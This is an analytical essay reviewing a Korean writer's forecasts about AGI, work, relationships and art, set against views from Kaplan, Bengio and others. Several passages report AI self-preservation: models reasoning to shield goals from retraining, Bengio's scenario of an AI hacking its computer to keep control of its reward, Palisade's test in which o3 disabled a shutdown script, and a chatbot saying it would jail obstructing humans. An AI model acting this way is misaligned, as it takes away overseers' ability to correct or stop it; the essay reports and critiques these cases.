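If he meant the ability to carry out a given goal without step-by-step instruction, the forecast was already out of date, because AI agents could do this when he spoke. By late 2026 they often worked through a day's worth of programming, choosing the steps and correcting their own mistakes. It remains unclear how long and how reliably they can work alone. JBNU ECLab's *키노트 발표 요약 (슬라이드 + 녹취록 종합)*, a Korean university laboratory's summary of a 2025 lecture by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that AI's planning horizon had been doubling every seven months, and more recently every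 four. If agents can now handle a one-day task and the slower rate continues for three years, they will be able to handle a task of about seven working weeks. At the faster rate, the task would take a person about two years. Such trends can stop, but even the slower one would transform what people can delegate.

Hong's story about an emotional chatbot suggests that Kim meant the other kind, the ability to choose one's own goals. The evidence for that ability is much weaker. In late 2026 safety researchers occasionally found models reasoning about how to protect their goals from further training. This is worrying, but a system can defend a goal without having chosen it, and these goals came from training or from what the models believed their developers wanted. An angry reply from ChatGPT is even weaker evidence, because the model learned from text that contains many angry replies.

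Training can also leave a machine with a goal that nobody intended and the machine didn't choose. This fits neither sense of autonomy, but it may be the most important case for safety. In the interview with Choi, Kim and his co-host raised the possibility that AI might behave as if it had autonomy and a self, whether or not it did. Such behavior is a better basis for a forecast than free will because researchers can test for it. They could look for a system that keeps pursuing an aim nobody gave it, across many tasks, and resists attempts to change that aim. Kim's forecast would be much more useful if he said whether he expects to see such a system by 2031.

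### Kaplan and Bengio

Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks such worries are misplaced. In Asia Economy's *AI New Year Interview* for 2024, he said there was "nothing to fear". He argued that machines will not attack us because they have no desires, and that AI is "pure and simple automation". He said building a system that could destroy humanity would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and even that might fail. He was more concerned about misuse, including fraud, new weapons and disinformation spread by authoritarian governments.

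Kaplan's comparison with the Manhattan Project is dated, because technology companies now spend several times the project's cost on AI every year. A machine can cause harm without aiming at it or wanting anything the way people do, so the danger would remain even if, as Kaplan could reply, none of these companies is trying to destroy humanity. A chess program, for example, blocks moves that would let its opponent win, though it feels no desire to win.

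Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, starts from this problem. Asia Economy's *'AI 4 Great Kings' Professor Bengio* reports a lecture he gave in Seoul on 5 November 2024. He said that unless engineers change how they design AI, it might become a machine with an instinct for self-preservation. We can turn off the computer for now, but a more advanced system might hack it and take control. He meant systems that learn by trying to earn a reward, which is a number that goes up when they do well. A system that gained control of its own reward could keep the number as high as possible, and would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking that control away.

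A 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade gives the warning some support. Palisade gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. In many runs o3 disabled the shutdown script and kept working, though it did so far less often when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The model may have learned in training to get round obstacles, which would be enough for the danger Bengio describes even if the model has no fear of death.

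Kim had made almost the same point in his column a month before the lecture, but he went on to imagine an AI that meditates in search of a self, while Bengio imagined one that takes over the computer. Kim's reasoning does not rule out Bengio's version. If a machine has to keep running to finish its work, the people who can switch it off are an obstacle, even if the machine meditates. Choi was not convinced that having a self means wanting to survive, but this argument applies to any machine with an unfinished task, whether or not it has a self.

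Kaplan's position is a weaker objection to Kim's worry about manipulation, because Kaplan also expects many people to become emotionally attached to AI and to find a comforting machine hard to resist. He and Kim can agree on that danger while disagreeing completely about whether a machine could have a will.

### What preparation would involve

Kaplan assumes that machines want nothing. He opposes a pause in research and wants governments to measure AI's effects first and regulate when the need is clear. He approved of an American order, since revoked, that required developers of very large systems to report their test results. Bengio thinks people will have to work to keep machines from wanting things. He wants engineers to build in safety from the start, and governments to support it with regulation, incentives and perhaps international treaties. According to JBNU ECLab, he argues that AI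 can do harm only if it has both the intention and the capability. Since capability is hard to limit, he concentrates on intention, and he has founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to work on AI safety.

Kim proposes no technical or legal safeguard in the extracts from *AGI, Angel or Devil?*, in his column or in the reported television remarks. He asks what choice we should make and leaves the question open. The publisher, not Kim, calls for "symbiosis", "political imagination" and "ethical judgment" on the bookseller's page. Kim and Kim Hye-yeon ended their interview series in February 2026 with a note in The Asia Business Daily, in which they asked for more questions and ceaseless dialogue instead of hasty answers. His earlier suggestion that people should bring AI up like a child is the closest to a proposal, since it at least concerns training, but he did not develop it into a method.

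It is odd for Kim to stop here when he thinks the golden hour is nearly over. Some fairly modest measures follow from his own worries. If manipulation is the more likely danger, developers could test chatbots for flattery before releasing them, and regulators could require them to publish the results. Independent researchers could follow heavy users over several months to see whether their judgement suffers. These measures would not stop a superintelligence that tried to take control, but they would be useful whether AGI arrived in three years or thirty.

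## Work, relationships and art alongside AI

Kim also writes about a less dramatic future, in which people keep control of AI but it changes how they earn a living, fall in love and make art. In chapter 3 of *AGI, Angel or Devil?*, excerpted by Librairie Coréenne, he admits that nobody can predict this future accurately, but thinks the past offers a glimpse of it. His forecasts rest on three assumptions: technology will keep advancing "until the world is destroyed", society and politics partly repeat themselves, and human nature stays the same. Together, he says, these often lead to events similar to past ones.

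### Does the past still help?

In practice, the method means taking something people have always wanted and asking how a new technology will supply it. Kim used courtship as an example at the women leaders' forum in October 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Female Leaders Should Nurture AI and Impart Identity* (2023). He said people used to court each other with thirty love letters, and now they send a cartoon dog on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. The letter writers don't understand this, but Kim said "young people always win in history". He therefore expects the next generation to accept mass-produced AI videos as real culture, whatever their parents think.

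Assuming that technology will advance doesn't tell us when particular advances will arrive. In his short history of AI in *챗GPT에게 묻는 한국의 미래* ("Korea's future, as asked of ChatGPT"; Kim, 2023), Kim recalls that experts in the 1950s expected to automate the translation of Russian papers in about six months. The best-known forecast of the time was three to five years, but the problem took more than sixty. Someone using Kim's method in 1990 could have predicted ChatGPT, but not whether it would arrive before a translation student graduated or after they retired.

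AGI is a harder case, and Kim has said so. At the 2023 forum he called generative AI a "black swan", an event that seems impossible until it happens, and said it "cannot be benchmarked" because nobody has been through it before. Two years later he was again basing forecasts on the past. The two positions are compatible if history is a better guide to what people will want than to what machines will be able to do. People will presumably still want company, status and entertainment after AGI.

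According to an early 2026 column from UNIST, English weavers smashed automatic looms in 1811, yet the looms created new kinds of jobs, and computers eliminated the job of human calculator but gave rise to the software industry. In each case, people moved to work that the machines could not do. AGI, by definition, could do that work too, so the past recoveries give little reason to expect another one. The constancy of human nature isn't a reason to expect one either, because we can't use it to predict what a machine that chooses its own goals will do.

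Professional Go provides one small precedent. In *The Future Came First* (2025), the novelist Jang Kang-myeong examines what happened to it after AlphaGo and argues that many industries will go through the same thing. Some players benefited from AI, but most were either overwhelmed or had to work alongside it. Professional Go survived because people pay to watch other people play. Few people would pay to watch an accountant work, so Go is a better guide to the future of sport and theatre than to that of office work.

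### The Mosaic moment

Kim develops this method most fully when he compares ChatGPT with the Mosaic browser. The internet was already old in 1993, but few people could imagine uses for it until they had tried it. He expects ordinary users of AI to invent applications that experts have not thought of, and the companies that first notice these needs and act on them to become the next technology giants. Asia Economy's *The Year ChatGPT Made Mass Production of Intellectual Labor Possible* (2023) reports that he was already predicting in October 2023 that consumers would produce many such ideas within one or two years.

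The history of the web supports the claim about users better than the claim about companies. Nobody at the University of Illinois, where Mosaic was written, was planning for online auctions or video bloggers. But the first companies to see an opportunity often lost it to later ones. Mosaic's leading programmer co-founded Netscape, whose browser dominated the web until Microsoft gave one away with Windows. Google came late to search, and Facebook came late to social networks.

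The web and AI also differ in who owns the underlying technology. Anyone could put up a website without permission from a browser company, but someone who builds a product on a large AI model usually rents the model from a company that can see which uses are popular and add them to its own chatbot. In 2023 many start-ups offered to answer questions about a customer's documents, and then ChatGPT began accepting uploaded files. Users may well discover the best applications, as Kim expects, while the profits go to the owners of the models.

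### Jobs and the next generation of experts

Kim does not predict mass unemployment. At a press conference in February 2023, he said he did not think writers, professors, journalists and lawyers would disappear (Hwang, 2023, *ChatGPT sparks trend in publication and sales of related books*). He expected a widening gap between people who use ChatGPT well and people who don't use it.

That October, Kim said that generative AI makes the mass production of intellectual labour possible. Factory automation raised manufacturing productivity throughout the 20th century, he explained, but office work lagged behind because machines could not do the thinking. Tolstoy needed six years to write *War and Peace*, and even the best computer would not have let him do it in six minutes. Kim said people would become more like football coaches, who might lose to any of their players one on one but know enough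 to direct them. Machines would produce ideas in bulk, and experts would check them and choose among them.

He supported this division of labour with a Wharton School experiment in which, he said, people's ideas were mostly average while the machine's were either very good or very strange. He probably meant a 2023 study that compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4. Of the 40 ideas that consumers rated highest, 35 came from GPT-4, which fits his account. But GPT-4's ideas also scored higher on average. The study supports letting machines produce ideas, but it is no evidence that experts are needed to pick the best, because the judges were ordinary consumers.

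Kim expects a "superstar economy", in which the best programmers, journalists and writers survive and get more work. The UNIST column describes a study that suggests the opposite. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues followed 5,172 customer-service agents whose company gave them an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among the least skilled fifth, but barely changed among the most skilled. Kim's prediction and the study's findings could hold for different occupations. A novelist or programmer can serve millions of customers with one piece of work, so those who are slightly better can take most of the market. A customer-service agent can talk to only a few people at a time, however good the software is.

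His warning that today's teenagers are the most vulnerable has held up better. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although there was no widespread displacement. AI may not be responsible for the whole gap. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring.

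The Korean figures look similar to the American ones. The Bank of Korea reported in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 had lost 211,000 jobs in three years, 208,000 of them in industries highly exposed to AI, while employment of people in their fifties had grown. Jang Ji-yeon writes in *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a paper on the government's AI policy, that companies are cutting recruitment because they expect AI to improve. If so, young people can lose jobs before AI can do them.

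Kim's picture of the human coach depends on expertise that people usually gain through junior work. Most football coaches used to be players, and most people who can spot a bad contract or a bug in a program learned by writing contracts and programs as juniors. If companies stop hiring juniors, there will eventually be nobody to check the machines' work. Kim said people would need expertise for this job but did not explain how they would get it.

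### Korea's national strategy

Kim's April 2023 article for Seoul National University's Asia Center opens with a page recommending that South Korea create jobs, retrain workers, protect personal data and draw up ethical guidelines. Readers could easily mistake these recommendations for Kim's own, because he reveals only afterwards that ChatGPT wrote the page at his request. He praises its grammar but finds its content not especially fresh. In the part he wrote himself, he says generative AI should make us worry about the future of all humanity as well as jobs and industry, and he offers no plan for Korea.

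His own comments on the subject are brief. At the forum he said that Korean students should be the first priority and that schools no longer need to teach everything. The philosopher Choi Jin-seok went much further when Kim interviewed him for Asia Economy in January 2025, arguing that South Korea had grown rich by following other countries and importing knowledge, but had never learned to set its own direction. Choi also thought people who use AI well would replace those who don't, which is close to what Kim had said in 2023.

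According to the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, President Lee Jae-myung's administration pledged 100 trillion won for AI policy and put 10.1 trillion won into its 2026 budget proposal. Lee also appointed the head of LG's AI research institute as science minister. If Kim is right about the Mosaic moment, the government should make sure many people can afford to experiment with AI, because nobody knows in advance who will find the valuable uses. Kim has not drawn this conclusion himself.

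### Love, conversation and Excel

Kim expects many people to date AI and fall in love with it. In the book he cites "British data" that men would prefer to date an AI if they could, and other data that many women would rather date a smart AI than a stupid man. He names no survey, sample or date, and his description is too general to identify a source. The question put to women is also loaded, since their answers could reflect a dislike of stupid men. A 2024 American survey gives a more cautious picture. YouGov asked 2,000 people under 40 for the Institute for Family Studies, and a quarter thought AI could replace real-life romance, but only 1 per cent said they already had an AI friend.

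Kim then asks whether this would be true love, and suggests that what seems fake to us may seem natural later. Attitudes could change, as they did about meeting a partner online, but that would not settle whether the love is returned. The person's feelings may be real, but whether the machine has any is a question about other minds, which Kim considers unanswerable. A more practical difference is that a company owns the AI partner. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, and some users grieved as if someone they loved had changed overnight. The company's control over the partner also makes Kim's worry about manipulation more serious, because people rarely suspect a partner of working for somebody else.

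On the KBS2 programme in May 2026, he said AI was changing how people talk to each other. According to An, Kim cited "a recent paper" that found changes over the past three years, and he said more young people were talking to friends in a "prompt-like" way because they dislike harsh criticism. He presumably meant that they say in advance what kind of answer they want, as a user does with a chatbot. An does not identify the paper. The closest well-known study is from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, whose researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers began to use more of the words that appear unusually often in its output, such as "delve" and "meticulous". This is good evidence that AI affects vocabulary, but not that it affects how friends handle criticism.

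In the same programme Kim predicted that people would use their brains less and that in 30 years they might have to pay to learn Excel as brain exercise. This is one of his strongest forecasts because it has a precedent. Machines took over most heavy lifting, and people with desk jobs now pay to lift weights. In 2023 he had said that generative AI would change Excel more than any other program because people would be able to ask questions about their data in ordinary language, which could make writing formulas unnecessary.

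The claim that we will use our brains less has some support. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and many could not quote from the essay they had just written. But less effort during a task does not prove a lasting loss of ability. A Polish study of colonoscopies, also published in 2025, is more worrying. After doctors got used to AI that pointed out possible growths, they found growths in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals may explain the drop. If AI was the cause, the skill faded within months, and this matters more than losing the ability to use spreadsheets because patients still depend on it.

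### Asking ChatGPT about the future

Kim tried out his advice to learn to talk to machines when he wrote *챗GPT에게 묻는 인류의 미래* ("Questions for ChatGPT about the Future of Humanity"), which he published in February 2023 with ChatGPT as co-author. He talked to ChatGPT in English throughout January about subjects including love, justice, death and God, and five people translated the conversations into Korean. Its first answers were vague, but they became more concrete when he planned his questions carefully. He concluded that people need to learn how to communicate with AI.

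Hwang reports that Kim once asked ChatGPT what heaven and hell were to it. "Heaven to me is when everything works as programmed," it answered. Kim asked what it would do if humans did not fit into this heaven. It said it would try to persuade them, and would jail them if they kept getting in the way.

Kim did not treat this as a confession, though it sounds like one. In the epilogue he called ChatGPT "an existential echo or a mirror" of human thoughts and sentences, and he told reporters it did not understand the questions. His reading is sensible, because his first question invited the model to speak as a being with its own idea of heaven, his second supplied the conflict, and fiction is full of machines that turn on humanity in that position. The exchange is therefore poor evidence of the model's goals, but it shows how easily a user can lead a chatbot into a sinister role without meaning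 to.

Kim's opinion of the technology rose quickly. By April 2023 he was writing that ChatGPT reasoned logically although nobody had taught it logic, and that such systems might be evolving into AGI. In a March 2024 column he was uneasy with the phrase "statistical parrot", which he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky. The original phrase, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues.

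For *챗GPT에(게) 묻다*, a scholarly review of the book, the reviewer also asked the book's co-author, ChatGPT, to review it, along with Google's Bard and Microsoft's new Bing. ChatGPT's review read smoothly but had no fresh point of view, much as Kim had found with its essay on Korea. The reviewer concluded that people who want to keep thinking for themselves should ask "why" rather than "what".

### Art that reminds us we are human

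In his March 2024 column *Art in the AI Era*, Kim considers why anyone should still make art. He starts with the philosopher Walter Benjamin, who wondered what would become of original artworks once photography and film could copy anything. Kim thinks the mass production of imagination is a similar shock. He asks why a writer should struggle for six years over a 1,200-page novel when AI may one day write one in six seconds and we no longer make our plates and bowls by hand. He answers with the video artist Nam June Paik's idea that art for people living among automated machines matters more than art made with the machines. Kim writes that art's most important task may be to remind us that "humans are still human".

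Benjamin was more hopeful than Kim suggests, since he thought film could free art from ritual and give it to the masses. The example of the plates also supports Kim's argument less than he might think, although people do still buy handmade pottery and pay extra for it. More importantly, his answer gives art a purpose without explaining why a person has to make it. If a machine wrote a novel that made readers think about death and what they owe their children, the novel would do what Kim asks of art.

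Jang Kang-myeong told Kim and Kim Hye-yeon that stories come from human frailty when they interviewed him in October 2024 for Asia Economy's *Jang Kangmyeong's Thoughts on Machines, Humans, and Stories*. In his view, people have bodies, feel pain and run out of time, and a machine without these experiences could not understand them even if it were conscious. He borrows an example from a Haruki Murakami novel in which a character turns down superhuman power because he loves his own weakness, along with summer beer and the sound of insects. Jang wants to preserve this frailty, but he does not claim that it makes people superior to machines.

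He also doubts that AI's stories can move readers deeply, but this part of his argument is vulnerable because readers have only the words on the page. In a study published in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed people poems by famous poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The participants could not reliably tell which were which, and on average they rated the imitations higher. They were not experts, and a short poem is much easier to imitate than a novel. Still, the result suggests that human frailty has less effect on how a text reads than on what we want from it. Someone who reads a memoir of grief usually wants to know that another person survived it, and would feel cheated if the story turned out to be nobody's.

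The curator Lee Dae-hyung was less sure that humans had any such territory. In Asia Economy's *Is Philosophy Still a Human-Only Domain in the AI Era?*, from April 2024, he told the two Kims that GPT-4 had made him question the art world's cherished belief that philosophy belongs to humans. He admired the artist Refik Anadol for letting AI produce forms that no human had planned. Yet he expected art to exist in a thousand years, because it grows out of whatever people lack. Lee's view is easier to defend than Jang's, since it would hold even if machines could write great novels. If stories became free and unlimited, people might start to miss something else, and artists would turn to that.

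In The Asia Business Daily's *Eating Food Made by Humans in the Age of AI* (2025), the documentary maker Lee Wook-jung predicted that machines would take over cheap, fast restaurants and that only the rich would eat food cooked by people. He expected most others to eat alone while talking to AI. If novels and concerts also became luxuries, the art that reminds us we are human would be available mainly to those who could pay for it. Kim does not consider this possibility in his column.

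Kim told the 2023 forum that AI would not win the Nobel Prize in Literature within 10 to 20 years, and could not create truly meaningful art or knowledge. About three years later, Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that he was wrong about knowledge. His literary forecast is harder to test, because the Nobel committee could refuse a machine the prize however good its books were.

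### What coexistence asks of people

Kim has used the word "coexistence" since at least March 2023, when he lectured at UNIST on whether people and machines could live together in the long run. He and Kim Hye-yeon later collected fifteen of their interviews in a book, *Between Humans*. In the prologue, they call people alive today *Homo medius*, humans in between, because we stand between the civilisation we built and an unknown one that AI will create. The publisher adds that *Homo promptus*, a human dependent on prompts, will come next. This is consistent with Kim's belief that human nature never changes, but only if "nature" means what people want and not what they know how to do.

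Kim advises individuals to subscribe to several AI services and experiment with them, learn to ask precise questions, and become expert enough in something to judge the answers. The linguist Shin Ji-young, one of the guests in the book, instead thinks the most important skill for the AI era is connecting more deeply with other people. Kim recommends that companies let machines produce in bulk, have experts select from the output, and watch closely what customers do with AI.

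He asks much less of governments, though his guests have said more on the subject. The biologist Choi Jaecheon told him in Asia Economy that coexistence was the answer, and that people should hand tasks to AI and work out how to share the resulting wealth fairly. The investor Lee Junpyo, in The Asia Business Daily's *In the AI Era, What Is Scarier Than a Bubble*, was more afraid of institutions that cannot keep up than of a crash in AI shares.

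Part of the vagueness comes from the word, which can mean living with a tool or with a being that has its own interests. Living with a tool means deciding who may use it, for what, and who is liable when it fails, while living with such a being would mean working out what each side owes the other. Kim moves between the two meanings, and he has the second in mind when he tells an audience of women leaders to raise AI like a child. So far governments mainly have to deal with the first, and his argument implies that if people are to supervise machines, somebody has to pay for beginners to learn their trade even when a machine could do the work more cheaply. Germany, where Kim took his doctorate, already has a version of this in its apprenticeships, in which companies train young people on the job and the state pays for their vocational schools.
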